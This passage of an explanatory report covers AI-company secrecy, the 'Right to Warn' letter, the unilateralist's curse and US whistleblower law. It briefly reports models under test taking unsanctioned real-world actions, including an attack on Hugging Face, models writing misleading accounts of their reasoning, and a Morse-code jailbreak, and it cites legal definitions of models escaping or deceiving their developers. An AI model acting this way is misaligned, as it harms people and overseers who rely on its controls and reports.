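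According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI later examined all his communications and questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. It then dismissed him, mainly for a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that this was part of his team's publicly announced mission.

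OpenAI also said Aschenbrenner had been unforthcoming because he couldn't remember who had received the document, although it was a shared online file and the company could have looked up the recipients. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him it would have given him only a warning if he hadn't written the security memo.

OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and it disagreed with his description of the company's security. Mowshowitz had written a few weeks earlier that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, the accusation of leaking was "at best a pretext".

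Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive material before sharing documents with outsiders. If their accounts are right, this precaution gives employees little protection, because the company can decide afterwards that something else in the document was confidential. Having somebody approve documents before they go out would be fairer to staff. But approval takes time, and evaluators who have access for only a few days may not get answers before they leave.

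Aschenbrenner shared a document of his own, whereas OpenAI had appointed Korbak to deal with METR, which makes it harder to tell where Korbak's authority ended. OpenAI told Aschenbrenner which line in the document it objected to, so he could argue publicly that the line was harmless. Korbak says he got no such details, and readers can't judge whether what he told METR was harmless.

Aschenbrenner also had more to lose by speaking than the public first knew. OpenAI dismissed him shortly before equity worth almost $1 million would have vested. It offered him the equity if he signed its exit papers, and he refused. Mowshowitz thought the timing was unlikely to be a coincidence. But a dismissal often falls close to some vesting date, and only OpenAI's internal messages could show whether managers considered this one.

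These two episodes are too few to show that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules to punish critics. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most engineers do, so they have more chances to break those rules. Even a company that enforced the rules impartially would dismiss a disproportionate number of safety researchers. A useful comparison would be how OpenAI has treated product or sales staff who told customers too much about an unreleased model. OpenAI has those records and could give an outside investigator the numbers without naming anyone.

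### METR's access and the effect on colleagues

In their letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". On 12 September, Sam Altman had expanded OpenAI's commitment to outside evaluators, and the company denied abandoning it. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to place assessors inside the company.

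OpenAI also credited Korbak on the November study of monitorability, with a note that he did the work while at the company. It was therefore still willing to publish bad news about its models' reasoning under the name of someone it had just dismissed for a breach of trust.

The effect on the remaining staff is harder to observe. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records exist and which odd results deserve attention, and an employee can stop volunteering this information without breaking any agreement. Wang thought the message to colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, employees who don't know those reasons can't tell how to avoid being dismissed too, so their safest course is to say less to METR.

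OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing anyone's personnel file. It could publish its rules for sharing information with evaluators, with examples of what staff may send on their own and what needs approval. It could also promise to tell employees in writing which rule they had broken before dismissing them for it.

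## Who should decide what the public is told?

Almost everyone in these disputes accepts that AI companies need some secrets, but they disagree about who should decide what stays secret. Employees made their main public case in an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam, one of those who responded, thought the signers were asking for something dangerous.

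### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen people signed the letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind, and one had previously worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked advanced AI companies to make four promises. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, explained what kind of information each promise would cover.

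| The company's promise | Information covered | Who may hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to ban criticism about risks, or take vested pay from critics | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
| To provide an anonymous way of raising concerns | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent expert body |
| To support a culture of open criticism | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The same bodies and the public |
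| Not to retaliate when other processes have failed | Any confidential information related to a concern | The public |

Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from other confidential information. For example, if managers told staff that they didn't care whether a system made fair decisions, an employee could repeat this in public, because it wouldn't reveal how the technology works.

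Most of the argument was about the promise not to retaliate against people who take confidential information to the public. The signers agreed that staff should first use an anonymous process, if an adequate one exists, and should reveal no more than they need to. Until one exists, they wanted staff to be free to go straight to the public. Saunders imagined a company that promises to answer reports within 30 days. An employee hears nothing in that time, so she talks to a reporter and keeps the confidential details to a minimum. He thought she would be wrong to instead skip the process and post a rant containing intellectual property.

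OpenAI's spokesperson replied that "rigorous debate is crucial", without committing the company to any of the promises. Google declined to comment.

### The argument for employees

AI companies expose people to risks they never agreed to. The signers listed dangers ranging from greater inequality to the loss of control over AI and human extinction. The worst of these were predictions in 2024 and still are, but Fortune (2026) noted that by September 2026 models under internal test at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world. A test that Hugging Face knew nothing about led to an attack on the company.

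One objection is that every industry imposes some risk on strangers, and in democracies governments set the limits, not individual workers. That is a good reason to tell a regulator before a newspaper. But a government can't limit a danger it doesn't know about. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, argues that without some view into the companies, officials might not know that a catastrophically dangerous model existed until after its release. It recommends compulsory reporting of capabilities and incidents, and protection for whistleblowers.

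Employees also know things that nobody else does. The signers wrote that companies had "only weak obligations" to share such information with governments and none to share it with civil society. This became less true in September 2025, when California's governor signed a transparency law for frontier AI, according to AIWI. But no law requires companies to publish everything their employees know.

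Sceptics can reply that insiders overestimate their knowledge. Blake Lemoine had better access to LaMDA than almost anyone and still drew a conclusion that his evidence didn't support. Insiders also miss things. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a model that consistently explained how to build bombs when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. This example partly helps the employees' case, because it shows the value of letting more people examine a model, and only staff and a few invited testers can do so before release. Still, an employee with the best evidence about a model can be a poor judge of whether to publish it.

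The signers next argued that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Jacob Hilton, who had also left OpenAI, gave an example in a statement reprinted by Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI had published a thorough plan for testing its models for serious dangers. If commercial pressure left the testers too little time to follow it, the public would have no good way to find out, and the testers would have nobody to tell except the company. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was appropriate. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

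But silence isn't always profitable. News of a powerful model attracts investors, even when the news is alarming, and OpenAI published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra on the day it launched. A more accurate claim is that a company profits from choosing what to disclose and when, which can mean saying nothing or exaggerating. This weaker premise still supports the signers' conclusion, and it also covers people like Satrajit Chatterjee, who thought Google had oversold an advance.

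Finally, the people who run a company's internal channels often answer to the people under criticism. Saunders's example of a bad channel is a telephone line to a single director, who can work out who is calling and may want to keep embarrassing reports quiet. At Google, the chair of the committee that rejected Chatterjee's paper reported up to one of the authors Chatterjee was criticising. Staff also can't rely on a channel or team that executives can abolish. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI has taken apart three of its safety structures, though it may have moved their work elsewhere.

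Some internal channels do work. Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, replied to Achiam in 2024 that colleagues had sought Askell's opinion on the ethics of planned launches, knowing that it might delay or stop them. Anthropic also had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its safety policy. These are good signs, but such channels depend on the goodwill of managers, and a new employee can't know how long that will last.

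Together, the premises are good reason to think that a company shouldn't be the only one to decide what the public is told, but they don't show that each employee should decide too. An outsider who can keep secrets, such as a regulator or an evaluator, might make better decisions than either.

### Did the signers have anything to reveal?

Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, thought anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. His *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) points out that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton thought the letter would reassure people who already feared AI that some insiders shared their concern, while sceptics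 would see another warning without proof.

The signers could answer that they were complaining about the very confidentiality agreements that stopped them from giving details. But this explains only part of the silence, because Neel Nanda wrote that he had no particular warning to give about his current or former employer, and had signed because any company trying to build AGI should have to earn the public's trust. The letter is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was hiding something in June 2024. That doesn't weaken the case for the four promises, since a rule can be worth having before anybody needs it.

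Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, criticised the signers for asking for legal protection before speaking out. He accepted that they might lose everything by speaking, but thought they should do it anyway if they really believed the world was in danger. This is a fair challenge to someone who is sure a disaster is coming, but most employees aren't sure. They have seen a worrying result and want somebody competent to look at it, and few will give up a career for that.

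### Dangerous knowledge and races

Achiam agreed that whistleblowers need some protection and that people should discuss the risks of AGI in public. But he wrote that releasing confidential information from frontier companies "can be outright dangerous", even when the motive is good. He thought the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose whatever they liked. He would have accepted a narrower request for freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential information.

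Disclosure can be dangerous even without technical details. Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguished harmful data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from harmful ideas, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A well-prepared rival may need only the idea, and sometimes only the news that somebody has made it work. Even repeating public facts can help an attacker choose among many possible methods by showing which ones worry experts.

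News that a technique works can lead a rival to develop it, even if the news includes no technical detail. Suppose a company could try to develop a new training technique for $100 million. Success would be worth $500 million, but the company's researchers think the technique has only a 10% chance of working. The expected return is $50 million, so the company doesn't try. Then an engineer at a competitor posts that the technique works, without explaining how. The researchers raise their estimate to 60%, the expected return rises to $300 million, and the company starts work.

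This is a serious argument against disclosing advances, but a company reveals the same thing when it launches a product, so an early disclosure usually shortens its lead by only some months. The company loses more if it never intended to release the model.

A leak can inform hostile governments as well as voters. This is the hardest objection for Ana, the engineer whose model can identify anonymous writers. If she announces the ability, a government hunting dissidents may decide to build such a model, but if she keeps quiet, the dissidents won't know to disguise their style. The side that knew less beforehand gains more from the announcement. A government with a large surveillance budget has probably thought of the idea already, while most dissidents haven't, so a warning may well do more good than harm. Announcing a new way to make a virus more dangerous would almost certainly do more harm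 than good, because ordinary people could do little with the warning.

Bostrom did not think information hazards always justify secrecy. He noted that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can make people more interested in it, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. When the danger comes from people knowing only part of the story, it may be better to tell them more. After the Q* leak, for example, OpenAI could have corrected the wilder guesses without explaining how the research worked.

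Disclosure may also speed up the race between AI companies. Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, warn, for example, that if a company reveals it has moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same. One remedy they suggest is to tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

Another answer to the worry about races comes from an argument Bostrom made about weapons. A country far ahead in military technology may gain little by inventing the next weapon, because its secrets eventually leak and its enemies get the weapon too. It might be safer inventing more slowly. Likewise, an AI company that fears a race should worry at least as much about making an advance as about an employee mentioning it. The company would probably reply that a rival will make the advance anyway, but if so, keeping it secret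 won't delay the rival for long.

### Users, investors and colleagues

An employee who wants to prove that a model behaves strangely may need to publish conversations that could reveal users' medical problems, business plans or names. Users gave this information to the company, not to the public. Ana's case is extreme because her most convincing evidence would be a list of anonymous writers and their real names.

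Privacy is a good reason not to publish raw logs, but it rarely justifies hiding what the model did. Staff can often reproduce strange behaviour with invented prompts, and Ana could test the model on volunteers or on authors who died long ago.

Investors have a claim to receive accurate information at the same time as everyone else. If an engineer tells a few friends that an unreleased model has failed its safety tests, those who own shares in the company can sell them to people who haven't heard. A false rumour may also cost shareholders money. This matters more now that Anthropic has listed its shares.

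But this argument favours telling everybody, which a company can do in a single announcement. It supports a delay while the company checks the facts, and it is a strong reason against private tips. It doesn't support permanent silence, because someone who buys shares because of an exaggerated claim about an advance has also received bad information.

Achiam's other main worry was trust between colleagues. He thought product staff would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the researchers to "scuttle" a launch or criticise it in public afterwards. The freedom to leak could therefore leave safety staff knowing less about possible dangers and less able to prevent bad decisions.

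Evidence from central banking supports both sides. In 1993 the committee that sets American interest rates became more open about its meetings, and detailed transcripts eventually became public. Bostrom cites a 2008 study by Meade and Stasavage, which found that members then voiced less dissent and that the quality of debate seemed to fall. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used computer analysis of what members said to study the same change. It found that members conformed more but also became more disciplined, as people do when they expect others to judge their work. The benefit from discipline appeared to outweigh the harm from conformity.

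AI companies can't apply this result directly. Committee members could prepare for their discussions knowing that the public would eventually see them in full. An engineer who fears a leak expects strangers to see one careless remark out of context, and better preparation offers little protection against that. The study therefore supports regular, planned publication more than it supports leaks.

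Askell's experience is the best reply to Achiam, because colleagues kept inviting someone they knew might object. Askell explained that those colleagues didn't want to launch a product with a serious problem and trusted Askell to be reasonable. But Askell was describing objections made inside the company, and Mowshowitz thought it was right to distinguish these from public disclosure. He considered it part of everyone's job to try to stop an unsafe launch from within, but thought breaking confidentiality needed a much better reason.

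For that reason he supported the letter's first three promises but not the fourth, which he expected to do more harm than good. He thought companies should at least not sue or blacklist someone who raises an alarm, though they could still fire that person. In an extreme emergency, he thought, the employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. Such a system would discourage people from leaking for trivial reasons. But it would also make speaking out easier for people with savings than for those with children and a mortgage, regardless of who is right.

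### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every employee is careful and cares only about the public good, they will disclose too much if each can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose several people know a secret that would do more harm than good if it came out. Each estimates the value of disclosing it, with some random error. Most of them correctly conclude that they should keep quiet. But any one of them can release the secret, so the outcome depends on whoever has made the largest error in favour of disclosure. The more people who know the secret, the larger that error is likely to be.

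If N people each have a probability p of wrongly deciding to disclose, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of 20 people has a 5% chance of wrongly disclosing a secret, the probability that all of them keep quiet is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one of them discloses it is about 64%.

The problem can arise even in a small group. In one of their examples, the harm from acting is as large as a typical error in people's estimates. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is good, so in a group of four, the chance that at least one person acts is about 50%.

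Bostrom and colleagues describe a real disclosure of this type from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the Cold War. Each of the four governments had decided to keep the secret, but the magazine's decision was enough to make it public. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too soon to tell whether publishing it had been a mistake.

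To reduce the problem, they suggest that people who know the secret discuss it before anyone acts. If that isn't possible, each person can require a larger apparent benefit before speaking, in case their own estimate is the most mistaken. Under the assumptions of their model, each member of a group of four should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as a typical error. In the example above, this would cut the chance of a harmful disclosure from about 50% to 9%. If disclosure were instead as beneficial as it was harmful in that example, someone would still speak 94% of the time.

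A group can also vote. If 20 people each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority wrongly votes for disclosure is less than one in a billion. Someone who can't organise a vote can try to imagine the result and act on it.

The result depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them, but the public might have voted in favour. Bostrom and colleagues also mention moral reasons for giving a vote to everyone a decision affects. In an AI company, a vote among the colleagues who know about a dangerous model would leave out the people at risk, and the voters may own shares whose value depends on the model's launch.

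### The same calculation with fear

The formula also applies to secrets that should come out. If each of 20 employees has a 5% chance of telling the public about a danger it should hear about, the chance that at least one speaks is about 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, that falls to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

A threat that prevents mistaken disclosures also prevents useful ones, so whether it is worth making depends on how common each kind is and how much is at stake. Suppose a company has 100 secrets, of which 90 should stay secret and ten should come out, and 20 people know each one. If each person has a 5% chance of disclosing each secret they know, about 58 secrets come out that shouldn't and six that should. If the threat lowers that chance to 1%, the numbers fall to 16 and two. The threat then prevents about 41 mistaken disclosures and four or five useful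 warnings, which is worthwhile unless the average useful warning does more than nine times as much good as the average mistaken disclosure does harm. The threat is probably worthwhile for ordinary product plans, but it could be a terrible mistake for evidence that a model is about to hurt a great many people.

A company might do better by improving its employees' judgement than by making them more afraid. If employees could confidentially consult someone knowledgeable, and this raised each person's chance of disclosing a real danger to 10% while lowering the chance of a mistaken disclosure to 1%, the public would hear of about 88% of real dangers and only about 18% of the other secrets. The percentages in all these examples are invented, and companies keep most of their secrets much better than this, but whatever the real figures, more fear cannot improve both results at once.

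*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are far too reluctant to act alone. Its author says they are discouraged by loyalty to friends, the wish to conform, lawsuits and lost promotions, and cites Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler as people who did great good by defying those around them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm historically, because the curse offset an even stronger pressure to conform, but they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures.

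AI employees feel some of this pressure. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, described it in a 2024 comment that Mowshowitz reprinted. Besides confidentiality agreements, Barnes mentioned that companies can become less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce their rules on that person more strictly, or make life harder for the critic's friends. Many researchers also prefer to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. So even if a company dropped every threat from its contracts, few people might speak out.

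### What the calculations leave out

The 20 employees in the example decide independently, but real colleagues read the same test results and talk to each other. If they all hold the same mistaken belief, the chance of a wrongful disclosure could be as low as 5%, because either all of them want to disclose or none does. One well-publicised dismissal can also frighten all 20 into being more cautious at once.

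Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone is trying to serve the common good. Some leakers want attention or revenge, which makes the problem worse. People who stay quiet may be protecting their pay, so their silence isn't good evidence that they considered disclosure harmful. A commenter on the LessWrong essay made this point about the Pentagon Papers, saying that many of the people who chose not to leak them had taken part in the conduct the papers revealed.

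Timing is missing too. A company can publish a secret later but can't take back one that is already out, so an employee who is unsure has a reason to wait. That reason disappears if the harm will come first, as it did at Hugging Face.

The formula also has only two options, full disclosure or none, but an employee can usually choose how much to reveal and to whom. Telling a regulator that a model escaped has most of the value of telling the public and is much less dangerous.

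The curse can affect executives too. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it works in reverse when any one person can block something, so a paper that needs approval from several managers may be rejected because of the most nervous one. One company can also build a dangerous model alone. Suppose five companies could each train a model that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58%. A company that cites the curse against its employees should therefore be willing to let somebody else check its decision to train or release a model.

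### Secrets that both sides would keep

Most people who want more disclosure accept secrecy for dangerous technical details. The "Right to Warn" signers wanted companies to be able to protect trade secrets. *The Singapore Consensus* encourages researchers to work together on testing for dangerous abilities, but notes that methods for drawing out more of those abilities could be too sensitive to share. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in a workshop on predicting harm from AI wanted to share general findings widely, but detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

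The same view appears in work on whether AI could be conscious, the question that divided Lemoine and Google. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends telling the public and other researchers as much as possible. But it recommends that a team that believes it has built a conscious system generally not publish the full technical details, because others could copy the system and mistreat it.

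*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can share evidence without sharing a dangerous ability. At the most open level, they publish their code, testing methods and overall results. If that would be unsafe, they can remove sensitive prompts or details of attacks and record why. They can also let approved outsiders repeat the work under an agreement. At the most restricted level, they announce that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen.

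Ana and her employer could both accept this scale and still disagree. Neither wants to publish the training technique. They might argue about whether to reveal that the model can identify anonymous writers, how often it succeeds, and how dangerous this is.

Ana should find it easiest to talk about the danger, because she can give her opinion without revealing a test result, and even Achiam approved of such discussion. But Jacob Coxon's resignation showed the weakness of warnings without details, which readers can only believe or disbelieve. To judge Ana's warning, they would need to know that the ability exists and roughly how well it works. A model that names the right writer 95 times in 100 is a threat to every dissident, while one that does so twice in 100 may be no better than a guess. Her employer could reasonably object that rivals would also learn from the success rate what they have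 to beat. An approximate figure would usually be enough for the public and less useful to a competitor.

The hardest cases are those in which the technique itself causes concern. Somebody told The Information that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. The design alarmed critics, but it was also a trade secret. OpenAI could have published how much harder Astra was to monitor without revealing the design, but outsiders would then have been less able to predict whether the next model would be worse. The letter's promise of open criticism would not have protected the source, since it excludes trade secrets. Its promise against retaliation might have, but only if the source had already tried an adequate internal process or OpenAI had none.

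## What does the law protect?

Since most Americans work at will, an engineer who speaks out about an AI model needs a law that forbids her company to punish her for it. Most such laws for private-sector workers protect people who report lawbreaking, and a company usually breaks no law by building a model with alarming abilities. These laws also rarely protect statements to the press.

LawAI, a legal research institute, gives an example in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. A company's tests show that its model, with a little prompting to get past its safeguards, can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. Under California's general whistleblower law, an employee who warns the government is protected only if the release broke a law or regulation.

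Congress has passed whistleblower laws for particular industries, such as aviation, nuclear power, mining and food, but not for AI. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) counts 44 states where employees can sue if their dismissal goes against clear public policy, but notes that courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statute that the employer broke. LawAI is a little more hopeful, because public safety can count as public policy, but warns that even a lawyer often can't predict the result, so an engineer has to decide whether to speak before she knows how a court would rule.

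The constitutional right to free speech doesn't help much, because it restrains the government, not private employers. Federal labour law protects ordinary employees who complain together about their working conditions, even to reporters, but a model's abilities are not working conditions.

### California's two laws

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, bars employers in every industry from punishing an employee for giving information to a government agency, a manager or a colleague who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation, but she is still protected if that belief turns out to be wrong.

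The section applies even if reporting problems is part of an employee's job. This matters to safety researchers because not every state protects such reports. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, warns that employers in other states may argue that a researcher who reported a danger was just doing her job and so was not a whistleblower.

Satrajit Chatterjee also had to show lawbreaking in his lawsuit against Google. A company can legally refuse to publish a research paper, so his case rested on his allegation of fraud.

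SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, goes further for some employees. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or have begun a training run that large. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify that January, but other companies have probably qualified since then by training newer models.

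SB 53 lets a "covered employee" report a danger even if no law has been broken. The text the California Legislature passed defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The employee may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

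A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
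- escape the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out some serious dangers. A model certain to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold, while one with a small chance of killing 1,000 could be above it if a court considered that chance material. A model that helped 100 criminals kill one person each would probably not qualify either, because the deaths would come from separate incidents. Nor would a cyberattack of any size if a person directed it.

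The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard the threshold is to meet. A member of the OpenAI team that noticed the early signs in May could have relied on this part of SB 53 only with good reason to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Nobody has reported losses on that scale from the break-in that followed.

It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone who works on information security, since theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. A California Legislature analysis shows that contractors were removed from the bill before it passed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, complained that the protections had been "winnowed down to only certain people", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s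 New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

Other employees can still report that a company has broken SB 53 itself, because section 1102.5 covers every law. A large developer breaks SB 53 if, for example, it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident to the state. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Mills's sources said in November that unreleased models sometimes wrote misleading versions of their reasoning, which might qualify. If a company had hidden such an incident from the state, any employee could report that without having to predict 50 casualties.

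### Proving retaliation

Companies rarely admit that they dismissed someone for raising a concern. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. They add that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

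California's SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

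OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its dismissal of Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a lawsuit under SB 53 could force it to produce some. But OpenAI's accusations concern their contact with outside organisations. Neither California law protects what an employee tells METR, because it is not a government agency, a manager or a colleague. So the two men would have to show that OpenAI really dismissed them for raising concerns with managers or officials.

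The fine for breaking section 1102.5 is at most $10,000 per violation, and SB 53 did not raise that limit for retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for SB 53's stricter duties, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The bigger threat is a lawsuit, in which the employee can recover her losses and legal costs.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. LawAI points out that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify the employee, which may be easy if only five people have seen a test result.

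### New York and the "substantial and specific danger" standard

New York protects reports of a much wider range of dangers. Section 740 of its Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) covers anything an employer does that an employee has good reason to consider a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The activity need not be illegal or threaten 50 people. The section also protects former employees and independent contractors.

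The same phrase has protected federal civil servants for decades. Courts assess such a danger by how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. A general fear that AI will end badly is therefore unlikely to qualify. An engineer has a better case if she can say that her company plans to release a model next month that, in tests, helped novices grow a dangerous virus. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic.

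If Ana, the engineer whose model can identify anonymous writers, worked in New York, she could try to use that state's standard. She would have to report something her company was doing, such as preparing to release the model without safeguards, because the model's ability alone is not an activity of the employer. Her company might reply that it has not yet released the model and that any harm to dissidents is too remote.

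New York employees must usually tell a supervisor about a problem and allow reasonable time to correct it before they go to a public body. They can skip this step if the danger is serious and imminent, or if they reasonably expect the company to hide the evidence. Public bodies include courts, police, regulators, Congress and elected local bodies, but not newspapers. Jacob Coxon testified before one such local body, the New York City Council, in October.

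Federal civil servants can sometimes go to the press as well. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, a former air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off some long flights. Civil servants lose this protection if the information is classified or a statute specifically forbids its disclosure. Ganz and Koch describe protection for public disclosure as unprecedented in the United States and advise legislators against including it. Their description is too sweeping, given MacLean's case, but it fits most laws covering private companies.

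### Trade secrets and reports to the SEC

An employee may be unable to explain evidence of lawbreaking without revealing a trade secret. Since 2016, federal law has given her immunity from trade-secret claims if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. As LawAI explains, her sole purpose must be to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. PolicyRisk, which reproduces the statute, notes that the immunity also covers contractors and consultants but does not excuse breaking into a computer system to get the material.

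The immunity covers only trade-secret claims, so it does not by itself stop a company from dismissing someone. Section 1102.5 does not fully fill this gap, because it allows employers to act against staff who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets.

SB 53 has no such exception for trade secrets, but it protects some reports that the federal immunity doesn't cover. Suppose a safety researcher tells the attorney general about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, and has to describe a secret training technique to explain it. SB 53 forbids her company to retaliate, but the federal immunity does not apply, because she is not reporting a suspected violation. A court might treat a trade-secret lawsuit against her as illegal retaliation, but she couldn't count on it. She would be safer describing what the model did and leaving out how the company built it. Wilson and colleagues argue that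 a finding of substantial risk is not necessarily a trade secret, even if the testing method is.

Under the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which the OpenAI whistleblowers invoked in 2024, "no person" may impede reports to the agency, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The phrase includes private companies, so the rule covered OpenAI and Anthropic before either had public shareholders.

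How much the rule helps depends on whether the SEC enforces it. The agency brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, but *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the SEC has since given them lower priority. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. A person whose report led to an $18 million penalty could receive $1.8 million to $5.4 million, which might match or exceed the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. But total awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and few people can safely count on receiving one.

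### Anthropic's staff after the listing

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). This gave its staff protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. According to the text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, the Act covers companies that have registered their shares under federal securities law, as those listed on an American exchange must. Staff at Google and Microsoft have had this protection for years.

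The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a listed company from punishing an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes to be fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds such as bank fraud, or a breach of any SEC rule. The Act protects reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or any member of Congress. No contract can waive these rights, and the company can't force her to take the dispute to private arbitration.

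The listing helps Anthropic's staff report a dangerous model when the danger makes something the company told investors misleading. It does not give them a general right to report dangerous models, because a dangerous ability is not in itself fraud. Suppose a listed company's filings warned that its models might one day be hard to contain, and an engineer knew that one already was. The warning could mislead investors by presenting an existing problem as a possibility, so she would have a reasonable argument for protection if she told the SEC. If the company had described the problem accurately, she would have nothing to report under this law, however dangerous the model was.

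Wilson and colleagues noticed the same weakness in the OpenAI whistleblowers' attempt to use securities law. Staff can argue that a company misled investors if it broke its public promises about safety, but not if it never made any, so employees of the most careless company may have the least protection.

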